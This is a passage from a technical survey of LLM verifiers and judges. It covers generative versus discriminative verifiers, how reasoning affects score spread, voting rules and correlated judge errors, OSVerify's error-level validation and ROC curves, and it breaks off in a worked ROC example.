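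Nearly all the probabilities can also fall close to 0 or 1, so that moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changes almost no verdicts. Sometimes the cause is rounding, which can be avoided by storing log-probabilities at full precision. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback gave overly extreme probabilities, and that dividing its log-odds by 2.5 largely corrected them. This rescaling spreads the scores out but can't separate solutions with identical scores.

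Scores pile up most when the verifier reasons in writing before it answers. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of several verdicts. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. The written reasoning had already reached a conclusion, and the verdict token only repeated it. The token's probability reflects how sure the model is of what it has just written, and may be a poor guide to whether the solution is correct.

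## Verifiers that reason before giving a verdict

When a verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, its final token adds little information, but it may catch errors that it would miss if it had to answer immediately. A generative verifier gives its verdict as text, often after writing this reasoning, or rationale. The older discriminative verifier reads the solution and outputs a number from a separate scoring layer, without writing any text.

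### How GenRM works

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) presents GenRM, the method that most later work builds on. Developers at the time usually trained verifiers as classifiers, teaching a language model to output a number close to 1 for correct solutions and close to 0 for incorrect ones.

The simplest form of GenRM keeps the model's ordinary text output. Each training example contains a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", followed by the correct reply. The verifier's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". This version did about as well as a classifier or slightly better, so the switch to text output explains little of GenRM's success.

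The text format does let developers train one model to verify solutions and to write them. Zhang and colleagues minimised a combined loss:

total loss = (loss on verification examples) + λ × (loss on correct solutions)

Each loss is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the next token of the training text, and λ sets the weight of the solution-writing examples. Including these examples improved verification on every task, but adding too many made it worse.

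GenRM-CoT ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) adds a rationale to the training text, a step-by-step check of the solution that comes before the final "Yes" or "No". Human-written rationales are expensive, so for school-level word problems Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write them. They discarded rationales with wrong verdicts, but a guess is right half the time, so this filter alone would have kept much bad reasoning. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that reached the correct answer. The verifier trained without the reference solution because it would not have one in use.

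A trained verifier can write different rationales for the same solution and reach different verdicts. GenRM-CoT samples K of them and averages the resulting probabilities:

score(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ)

Here x is the problem, y is the solution, vᵢ is the i-th rationale, and the sum runs from 1 to K. Zhang and colleagues used 32 rationales unless they stated otherwise.

In one of their examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that Tim saves $42 when he really saves $34. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT recalculated the price of the bundle, found the mistake, and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

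GenRM-CoT gave two other wrong solutions in the paper scores of 0.438 and 0.2498. These are almost exactly 14/32 and 8/32, as the formula gives when every rationale ends with a probability very close to 0 or 1. In these cases, the average was in effect the share of rationales that accepted the solution.

GenRM-CoT raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, even though the verifier had trained only on school-level problems. These results measure how well the verifier picks the best of several samples, not its false acceptance or false rejection rate.

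Much of the improvement also comes from having any trained verifier. On a set of abstract algebra questions, the generator alone got 37.9% right. Choosing among its samples with a classifier raised accuracy to 50%, and choosing with GenRM-CoT raised it to 53.5%.

### A better tradeoff or a stricter verifier

If a verifier starts accepting fewer wrong solutions, it may have become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, or it may just have become stricter. Becoming stricter moves it along the same ROC curve, so it also rejects more correct solutions, whereas becoming better at telling them apart raises the curve.

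The strongest evidence for a higher curve comes from *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to check answers to competition problems, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising incorrect ones. Shi and Jin left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because the verifier could learn from them to judge the problem's difficulty instead of the solution. As the rationales grew longer during training, the verifier's accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5%.

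Heimdall's accuracy is high enough that both of its error rates must be fairly low. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model Shi and Jin used to write solutions gets about 67% of these problems right. At that base rate, an overall error of 5.5% limits false rejection to about 8% and false acceptance to about 17%. The result is somewhat optimistic because Shi and Jin also used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the verifier to keep. But majority voting over many rationales brought accuracy to about 96% on the 2025 problems, close to the 97.5% it reached on the 2024 ones.

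Training on proofs gave a less encouraging result. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. They then tested it on solutions, half right and half wrong, to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Each verdict was the majority of five judgments. The false acceptance rates below follow from the precision and true positive rate they report.

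| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt | 75% | 54% | 58% |
| Balanced prompt | 67% | 44% | 60% |
| Balanced prompt, after training | 17% | 10% | 63% |
| Strict prompt | 16% | 8% | 65% |
| Strict prompt, after training | 23% | 12% | 66% |

With the balanced prompt, training cut the false acceptance rate from 44% to 10%, but also the share of correct solutions accepted from 67% to 17%. Randomly rejecting three quarters of the solutions that the untrained verifier accepted would have had almost the same effect. Some of the trained verifier's rejections of correct solutions may be justified, because a solution is labeled correct whenever its final answer is correct, even if its argument has gaps.

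The trained verifier looked better on 204 human-graded competition proofs. With the balanced prompt, training raised precision from 22.9% to 54.0%, while the true positive rate fell only from nearly 100% to 94.6%. Those figures imply that the trained verifier accepted about three quarters fewer flawed proofs. But the untrained model reached 57.6% precision with the strict prompt, at a true positive rate of 87.1%, so a stricter prompt alone could achieve much of the gain.

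Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier mainly learned to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated, without getting much better at mathematics. Their training dataset makes this plausible, because a crude rule based only on the word "triangle" in the problem and a dashed divider in the text correctly classified 65% of the dataset's test proofs, more than GPT-4.1 did.

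### When reasoning hurts at strict limits

Two ROC curves can also cross, in which case the better verifier depends on the operating point. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Reasoning's Razor* when they compared models with and without reasoning on two tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source passage does not support. They treat a detected problem as the positive result, so their false positive is a false rejection in the terms used here.

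Reasoning usually improved accuracy and AUROC. But at the default threshold, a Llama-3-8B model that was fine-tuned for safety and reasoned before its verdict rejected 15.3% of safe texts and caught 76.9% of unsafe ones. When Chegini and colleagues tightened the threshold to limit false rejections to 5%, 3% and 1%, the model caught 46.0%, 32.2% and 13.8% of unsafe texts. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the 1% limit. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can improve even when detection at a strict limit gets worse.

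Rationales do harm when they reach the wrong conclusion. Extreme scores alone aren't a problem, since stretching a scale leaves the ranking unchanged. Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the verdict probabilities at that point. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. That put its score among those of genuinely unsafe texts, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging it would also miss many of them.

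The extreme scores still contained some information. With the limit tightened from 15.3% to 1%, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts. It would have caught about 5% if the order of those scores had been random.

The effect depends on the scoring method. Chegini and colleagues compared two scores from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. One was the probability of the verdict token, and the other was a confidence that the model stated as a number. The table shows the average share of unsafe texts caught across nine datasets with false rejections limited to 1%.

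| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated confidences, but the token probability without reasoning was still the best of the four. On several datasets, the stated confidences caught nothing at this limit because they took too few distinct values to allow a threshold that strict.

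Reasoning can help even under a strict limit on false rejections if it rarely leads the verifier to reject valid answers. On questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, again at 1% false rejection. Its false rejection rate at the default threshold was only 2.4%, so few confident mistakes made the 1% limit hard to meet. Reasoning is more likely to hurt when the verifier's rationales wrongly reject valid cases at a rate far above the developer's limit.

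These experiments limit false rejections, so they apply most directly to someone screening for rare valid solutions. They don't measure what happens when the user limits false acceptances. Reasoning produced more extreme scores for both safe and unsafe texts, which suggests a similar problem in that case, but checking mathematics may differ from detecting unsafe text.

### What one rationale leaves to threshold

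In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, a study of preference judging, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate responses from 1 to 9 and read the probability of every rating. Reasoning narrowed the spread of ratings in every setting they measured. With the scale converted to 0 to 1, GPT-4o's ratings of single responses on one benchmark had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

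When verdicts were based on the probability-weighted average rating, models did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. The size of the loss from reasoning varied a lot. On one benchmark, reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.0% to 87.4%. Reasoning often helped the smaller models when they had to name the better of two responses instead of rating them.

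The result doesn't contradict GenRM's. Wang and colleagues asked for one brief rationale, and three of their four models were general-purpose, while GenRM-CoT was trained for verification and usually averaged over 32 rationales. Wang and colleagues' judges also had to pick the response that people preferred, which may require less step-by-step checking than finding an arithmetic mistake.

One reason for the narrowing is that models tend to argue for a single outcome when they write a rationale. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts medical risks from patient records, reports that models' reasoning usually supports one outcome instead of weighing the evidence on both sides. In the fact-checking experiment from *Cherry-pick Override*, the judge wrongly picked a side on conflicting evidence 57 times, and the correct verdict was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

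The choice of model also matters. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), on the memory of long-running agents, attributes near-binary verdicts to the models rather than to the way it reads their scores. For 84–99% of Gemma's scores, one of the two verdicts was missing even from the 100 most likely tokens. In an audited sample of Gemma and Qwen verdicts, the less likely verdict had a median probability of about one in ten billion. The experimenters gave up on tuning a threshold for Gemma and Llama and used whichever verdict was more likely.

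With scores like these, a single run gives roughly one operating point. Averaging over multiple rationales restores a graded score, but it can take many samples. In the medical predictions, averaging sampled yes-or-no answers beat a single stated probability only at around 30 samples.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to combine a score produced with reasoning and one produced without it. Chegini and colleagues took an equal-weight average of the two for QwQ-32B. On the Covid-19 questions, the average caught 79.2% of unsupported answers at 1% false rejection, more than either score alone. It matched or beat the better of the two across their six datasets of this kind. They also tried telling the model to call a text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain. On one dataset of chatbot messages, this raised the share of unsafe messages caught with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%,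 but overall the model still did better without reasoning.

Some benefits of reasoning don't show up in the spread of scores. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a small Qwen3 model was less swayed by irrelevant features, such as the order of the answers, when it reasoned before judging. If a verifier is swayed by such features, its error rates can change with the formatting of its input, and no threshold will fix that.

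### Whether the rationales are worth their cost

A rationale can be longer than the solution it checks, and the same compute could go towards writing more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these two uses. One method samples many solutions and returns the most common answer, with no verifier. This is self-consistency, or majority voting. The other samples fewer solutions and has a generative verifier choose among them. They measured its compute as

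C = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of rationales per solution, and λ is now the length of a rationale relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifiers had a λ of 2. Checking each solution with 32 rationales therefore makes it cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

| Model and problems | Compute needed to match majority voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over majority voting |
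|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |

The multiples are relative to the compute at which majority voting reaches its best result. Below the first multiple, majority voting is the better use of compute. Above it, voting has stopped improving and the verifier can improve the result, especially on hard problems where the most common answer is often wrong. Training the verifier changes these multiples considerably, since a fine-tuned verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted one needed to reach the same result.

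Montgomery and colleagues directly compared discriminative and generative verifiers on the 2025 AIME. Their discriminative verifier was a classifier they trained with 1.5 billion parameters, and the generative one was Heimdall, which has 32 billion. Scoring 32 solutions with the classifier added 2% to the compute needed to write them, while having Heimdall check each solution once added more than 150%.

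Picking the classifier's top-scoring solution out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from majority voting. Combining the two, by adding up the classifier's scores for each distinct answer and returning the answer with the highest total, gave 68.8%. A similar method that averages the scores and penalises answers that few solutions reach gave 69.1%.

When Heimdall wrote two rationales per solution, its most efficient setting, these combined methods outperformed it at compute budgets below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem. That is enough to write roughly 35 solutions and score them with the classifier, or to write eight or nine and have Heimdall check each one twice. On a single H100 graphics processor, the crossover came at 22.5 minutes of running time. The classifier's lead reached 15.3 percentage points at 13.8 minutes but fell to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes.

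Above the crossover, Heimdall did better. Shi and Jin report that it raised the same solver's accuracy on these problems from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the compute, and to 83.3% with still more. The classifier is therefore better when compute is limited and extra solutions are still likely to include the right answer, while Heimdall is better when the solver has produced the right answer in at least one sample and the remaining difficulty is recognising it.

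Both comparisons rely on final answers that a program can match and count. Written proofs rarely allow that, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look different. Someone judging a single submitted solution also has no other samples to count, so the trade-off is between accuracy and waiting time. On Montgomery and colleagues' hardware, the classifier scored one solution in 0.05 seconds, while two Heimdall rationales took about nine minutes.

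The extra time does not guarantee a correct verdict either. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5, with reasoning set to high, judge 48 proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five judgements did not fix the problem, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare against.

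## Sampling several verdicts and counting votes

Running a verifier several times on the same solution gives a graded score, which a single written rationale usually does not. The score is the share of runs that accept the solution, much as GenRM-CoT averages over rationales. Runs can reach different verdicts because the model samples its text partly at random.

### Voting rules as thresholds

With five votes, a solution can receive from zero to five acceptances. A voting rule sets how many are enough, so it is a threshold on the score. Majority voting requires three acceptances, pessimistic voting requires all five, and optimistic voting requires only one. A minority veto rejects a solution once a set number of votes, fewer than half, are against it.

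Suppose each vote accepts a valid solution with probability 0.9 and an invalid one with probability 0.4, and the votes are independent. If each vote accepts a solution with probability q, the chance of at least t acceptances among n votes is

Σ (from k = t to n) C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k votes out of n. Setting q to 0.4 gives the false acceptance rate. Setting q to 0.9 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the false rejection rate.

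| Acceptances needed, out of 5 | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (reject if any vote rejects) | 41% | 1% |
| 4 (veto by two votes) | 8% | 9% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 66% |
| 1 (reject only if all reject) | 0.001% | 92% |

A single vote falsely rejects 10% of valid solutions and falsely accepts 40% of invalid ones. If votes were independent, taking the majority of five would nearly eliminate false rejections but do little about false acceptances, because an invalid solution gets two acceptances on average and often gets a third by chance. Requiring four acceptances out of five would make both error rates lower than with a single vote. With 25 votes and a threshold of 17, both would fall below 0.5%, but this would take more compute.

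### Votes that share their mistakes

Now suppose the verifier accepts the same 40% of invalid solutions on every run and rejects the same 10% of valid ones. A single vote has the same error rates as before, but the five votes on each solution always agree, so every rule in the table gives 10% false rejection and 40% false acceptance. Telling this verifier apart from the independent one requires repeated votes on the same solutions.

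Real verifiers fall between these extremes. A common model gives each solution its own acceptance probability and treats votes on the same solution as independent given that probability. The more these probabilities vary across solutions, the higher the correlation between votes. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same average acceptance probabilities of 0.9 for valid solutions and 0.4 for invalid ones, requiring at least four acceptances out of five gives 13% false rejection and 28% false acceptance. Requiring all five acceptances lets through 17% of invalid solutions, compared with 1% if the votes were independent.

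*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading calls by language models, calculates how correlated errors affect a majority vote among three voters who are each right with probability p. As the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the majority's accuracy falls from 3p² − 2p³ to p. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time at a correlation of 0, 81.6% at 0.5, and 80% at 1.

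Errors are most correlated when all the votes come from one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled each judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This gain alone is weak evidence of the effect of correlation, because independent voting would have lowered the accuracy of a judge that is wrong more than half the time. Stronger evidence comes from predictions of jury accuracy, which were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence and by 0.8 when they used the measured correlation.

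Mixing models helps, though less than their different makers might suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an effective number of independent votes:

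effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had a ρ of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same ρ could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

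Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same quantity for judges choosing the better of two responses. One jury had five small open models with two prompts each, and another had three leading models from different companies.

| Jury | Error correlation | Effective votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 model, sampled 5 times | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 | Yang and colleagues |
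| MiniMax model, sampled 5 times | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 | Yang and colleagues |
| 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |

The three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Asking the judges to reason first raised the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

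Kohli's panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguous items don't fully explain the shortfall. They could explain some of it, because nine sensible judges might all disagree with a narrow human majority.

The effective number of votes doesn't predict how accurate a jury will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The enlarged jury's majority was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, below the 93.3% that the three leading models achieved alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the enlarged jury did best, at 71.3%. A single good judge can also beat the whole panel. Kohli's best judge was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel's majority on one dataset and 0.2 points less accurate on another. But identifying the best judge requires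 labelled data, and so does choosing a voting rule.

Correlated votes can also mislead anyone who uses a jury to compare two systems. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when each pair of responses counted once.

### Rules stricter than a majority

These correlations combine false acceptances and false rejections. The student-code experiment by Jain and colleagues separates them and found that the shared mistakes were mainly false acceptances. The fourteen validators unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid feedback items but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones.

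A majority vote of the fourteen validators had a true negative rate of only 19.2%. Rejecting an item when at least four validators rejected it raised that rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid items. Rejecting an item when any single validator rejected it would have caught only about three quarters of the invalid items, because all fourteen validators accepted the rest. It would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid ones.

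Jain and colleagues picked four votes because it gave the best estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error in those estimates was 2.8 percentage points, against 4.8 for majority voting. In such an estimate, false rejections and false acceptances can cancel out. Among 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, the four-vote veto would make about 42 false rejections and 52 false acceptances, so the estimated share of valid items would be off by one point even though 94 verdicts were wrong. Someone filtering feedback before students see it might prefer a different number, because the errors don't cancel out for that purpose. Choosing the number this way requires human labels, and Jain and colleagues reported the veto's results on the same labelled items they had used to choose it, so the veto may do worse on new items.

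Missing votes are a practical reason to prefer the veto. About 9.7% of the validators' outputs had no usable label, for example because the model had misquoted the feedback it was judging. Majority voting required eight acceptances, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection, and the largest estimation error was 14.8 points before Jain and colleagues repaired the data. The veto counts only explicit rejections, so missing votes hardly affected it. Requiring 11 acceptances out of 14 is equivalent to the veto when every vote is present, but it would reject more items when votes are missing.

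Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue for the strictest rule, which rejects a proof if any vote finds an error. They reason that errors are hard to find, so a single vote often misses them, but that a reported error is usually well founded. On Olympiad proofs, adding votes steadily improved the results of this rule but barely changed those of majority voting. They measured performance by the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, which favours settings where the two are close. By that measure, a threshold of half the votes is too lenient for a verifier that leans towards acceptance, so majority voting can fail even when the votes contain useful information.

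Their best version also changes which part of the proof each vote covers. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. Compared with a single check, this reduced false acceptances with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from about 32% to 16%, but raised false rejections from 8% to 14%.

Some of those apparent false rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had passed and GPT-5-mini had rejected. In 10, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in 6 a minor one, and in 4 its objection was nonsense. For the weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The argument that a reported error is usually real therefore holds only for strong models. The review covered only rejected proofs, so it doesn't measure how many flawed proofs both the graders and the model passed.

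Mahdavi and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which did worse. GPT-OSS-120B divided each proof into steps, judged each step separately, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. Their figures imply that false acceptance fell from about 8% to 1%, while false rejection rose from 21.5% to 63.6%. Each extra check is another chance to reject a valid proof, so a verifier that wrongly faults 2% of sound steps will reject about a third of valid 20-step proofs. Grading standards also contributed, because Mahdavi and colleagues counted proofs with 6 points out of 7 as valid, and a step-by-step check may well object to the flaw that lost the seventh point.

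### Voting under a cap on false rejections

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tests how much voting can filter out when a user can tolerate very few false rejections. It uses three sets of mathematical solutions: 108 to undergraduate competition problems (Putnam100), 200 to competition problems (Hard2Verify), and 94 to research-level problems (FirstProof-Eval). The table gives the share of invalid solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected when false rejections could not exceed 5%. An entry of 0% means that the rule broke this limit, so the only option left was to accept every solution.

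| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Reject if any of 16 votes rejects | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Reject only if all 16 reject | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Best threshold on 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |

Pessimistic voting almost always exceeded the limit on false rejections, while optimistic voting stayed within it but accepted most invalid solutions. The best threshold lay between them, though the right rule depends heavily on the dataset. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini never voted to reject a valid solution, so pessimistic voting was the best possible rule and stopped 82.9% of invalid solutions. On the other two datasets, pessimistic voting with the same model exceeded even a 10% limit.

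Huang and colleagues' results don't conflict with this, because their performance measure allowed a false rejection rate of 14%, nearly three times the limit in the table.

Adding votes soon stops helping. When the number of votes rose from 16 to 64, GPT-OSS-120B's true negative rate under the 5% limit fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. (The 16-vote figures differ slightly from the table's, which average over many random draws of 16.) Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar plateau at about 20 to 32 votes per proof when they used votes to pick the best of several proofs.

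The plateau occurs because extra votes only improve the estimate of how often the model would reject a particular solution. Once that estimate is accurate, the remaining errors come from solutions that the model consistently misjudges. On Putnam100, a 5% limit on false rejections allows two among 50 valid solutions. The threshold must pass the other 48, including those that the model usually rejects, so it also passes every invalid solution that the model rejects no more often than the most frequently rejected of the 48.

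### Voting on specific errors

OSVerify, the same paper's method, spends its votes on specific errors instead of whole solutions, on the theory that checking a named error is easier than finding one. It works as follows:

1. The model splits the solution into two parts and splits each part again, unless a part is already too simple to divide. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces.
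2. For each piece, the model reads the problem and the full solution, concentrates on that piece, and lists possible errors. It describes where each error occurs and how it would undermine the result.
3. A validator, which can be the same model with a different prompt, judges each listed error 16 times. Each time it calls the error unreal, minor or substantial.
4. The error with the largest share of "substantial" votes determines the solution's score.

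If p(e) is the share of votes that call error e substantial, the score is

score = 1 − (largest p(e) among the listed errors)

A solution with no listed errors scores 1. For the proof that subtracts two lower bounds, concluding from x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 3 that x − y ≥ 2, the model might object that lower bounds can't be subtracted and that the proof never says x is a real number. If the validator calls the first objection substantial in 15 of its 16 votes and the second in 1, the score is 1 − 15/16, or about 0.06. As in pessimistic voting, a single fatal error is enough to give the solution a low score, but a false alarm lowers the score much only if the validator repeatedly votes that it is substantial.

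| Method, 5% limit on false rejection | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

On Putnam100, OSVerify with GPT-OSS-120B would leave experts to read about 30 of every 100 invalid solutions, compared with 62 after voting. The table already shows voting at its best threshold, so changing the threshold on the whole-solution votes could not have achieved this. The gain was smallest for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, where voting already did well.

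The experimenters also compared the two kinds of judgment on FirstProof-Eval, where GPT-OSS-120B's votes had an AUROC of 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on individual errors. The gap supports the theory that named errors are easier to judge, but the two figures measure different tasks. The first uses human labels for solutions, while the second uses another model's labels for errors. An unlisted error lowers the first figure but isn't counted in the second.

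Unlisted errors limit the whole method because the validator can't confirm a fatal error that the model never lists, and the solution then usually passes at any useful threshold. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify had already reached this limit with an untrained validator, so training the validator couldn't improve the result.

A different way of finding errors can catch more invalid proofs. PFBV, an existing verifier, rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each block. With false rejections limited to 5%, voting with PFBV caught 89.6% of invalid Hard2Verify solutions. Adding OSVerify's validation of each reported error raised this to 94.4%, compared with 84.7% for OSVerify using its own search. With no false rejections allowed, adding validation raised PFBV's catch rate from 0% to 92.6%.

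### Training the validator

The trained validator learned from 1,687 proposed errors, 784 of them substantial. Any error the model had listed in a valid solution counted as not substantial. For invalid solutions, the experimenters showed an untrained validator the reference answer and counted an error as substantial only if at least three of five votes agreed. They then trained GPT-OSS-120B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label.

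Training helped most when the experimenters allowed no false rejections. Under that condition, it raised the true negative rate on Putnam100 from 0% to 85.8%. The rate had been 0% because the untrained validator had confirmed, with full confidence, an unfounded objection to at least one valid solution.

Part of the Putnam100 gain may have come from the validator learning to trust the style of official solutions rather than getting better at checking mathematics. All of the set's valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive, while language models wrote all of the invalid ones. More than 60% of the training examples also came from Putnam problems. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly suspected that their trained verifier had learned to recognise the look of a poor proof. Training raised the true negative rate by only about 4 points on FirstProof-Eval, which mixes human and model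 solutions, and brought no gain on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions.

### Costs and small test sets

OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, with roughly half going to validation and more than a quarter to splitting the solutions into pieces. It still used compute more efficiently than voting. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 solution and the 5% limit, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and OSVerify with the trained validator 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate OSVerify's advantage, because the experimenters reported the best combination of search depth and vote count at each budget, and OSVerify has more combinations to choose from.

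Stricter limits on false rejections require more votes. On FirstProof-Eval with no false rejections allowed, going from 10 to 30 votes per error raised the true negative rate from 38.7% to 56.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 13.6% to 52.3% for GPT-5-mini. When the limit on false rejections was 10%, a few votes were generally enough.

All of these rates rest on few valid solutions: 50 in Putnam100, 37 in Hard2Verify and 35 in FirstProof-Eval. A 5% limit allows two false rejections in the first set and one in each of the others, so a single unusual solution can shift the threshold a lot. OSVerify's 70.4% on Putnam100 had a standard deviation of 14 points from redrawing the votes alone. Two false rejections among 50 valid solutions are compatible with a true false-rejection rate of nearly 14%. The experimenters chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure these rates, but OSVerify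 kept a large lead over voting when they set the threshold on separate Putnam problems.

The validator's instructions also affect the error rates. On Hard2Verify, the validator is told to treat a missing nontrivial argument as substantial, while on FirstProof-Eval it is told to accept an expert's sketch. The experimenters also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results held up after correction. Choosing a threshold can't settle whether a filter should reject such papers, because that depends on what its user means by "valid".

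The error rate in a benchmark's labels can exceed the error limit being tested. When the experimenters rechecked Hard2Verify, they found serious flaws in five of the 42 solutions labelled valid, and a human expert agreed. A perfect verifier would have rejected those five, giving it a false rejection rate of 12% against the original labels.

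## Measuring the tradeoff with ROC and precision-recall curves

ROC and precision-recall curves show how a verifier performs at every threshold. Either curve requires only a set of solutions with trusted labels and the verifier's score for each.

### A ROC curve from ten solutions

Suppose a verifier scores five valid solutions at 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five invalid ones at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. We build the ROC curve by starting with a threshold above every score, lowering it to each distinct score in turn, and counting the valid and invalid solutions the verifier accepts at each threshold.

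| Threshold | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | True positive rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 60% |
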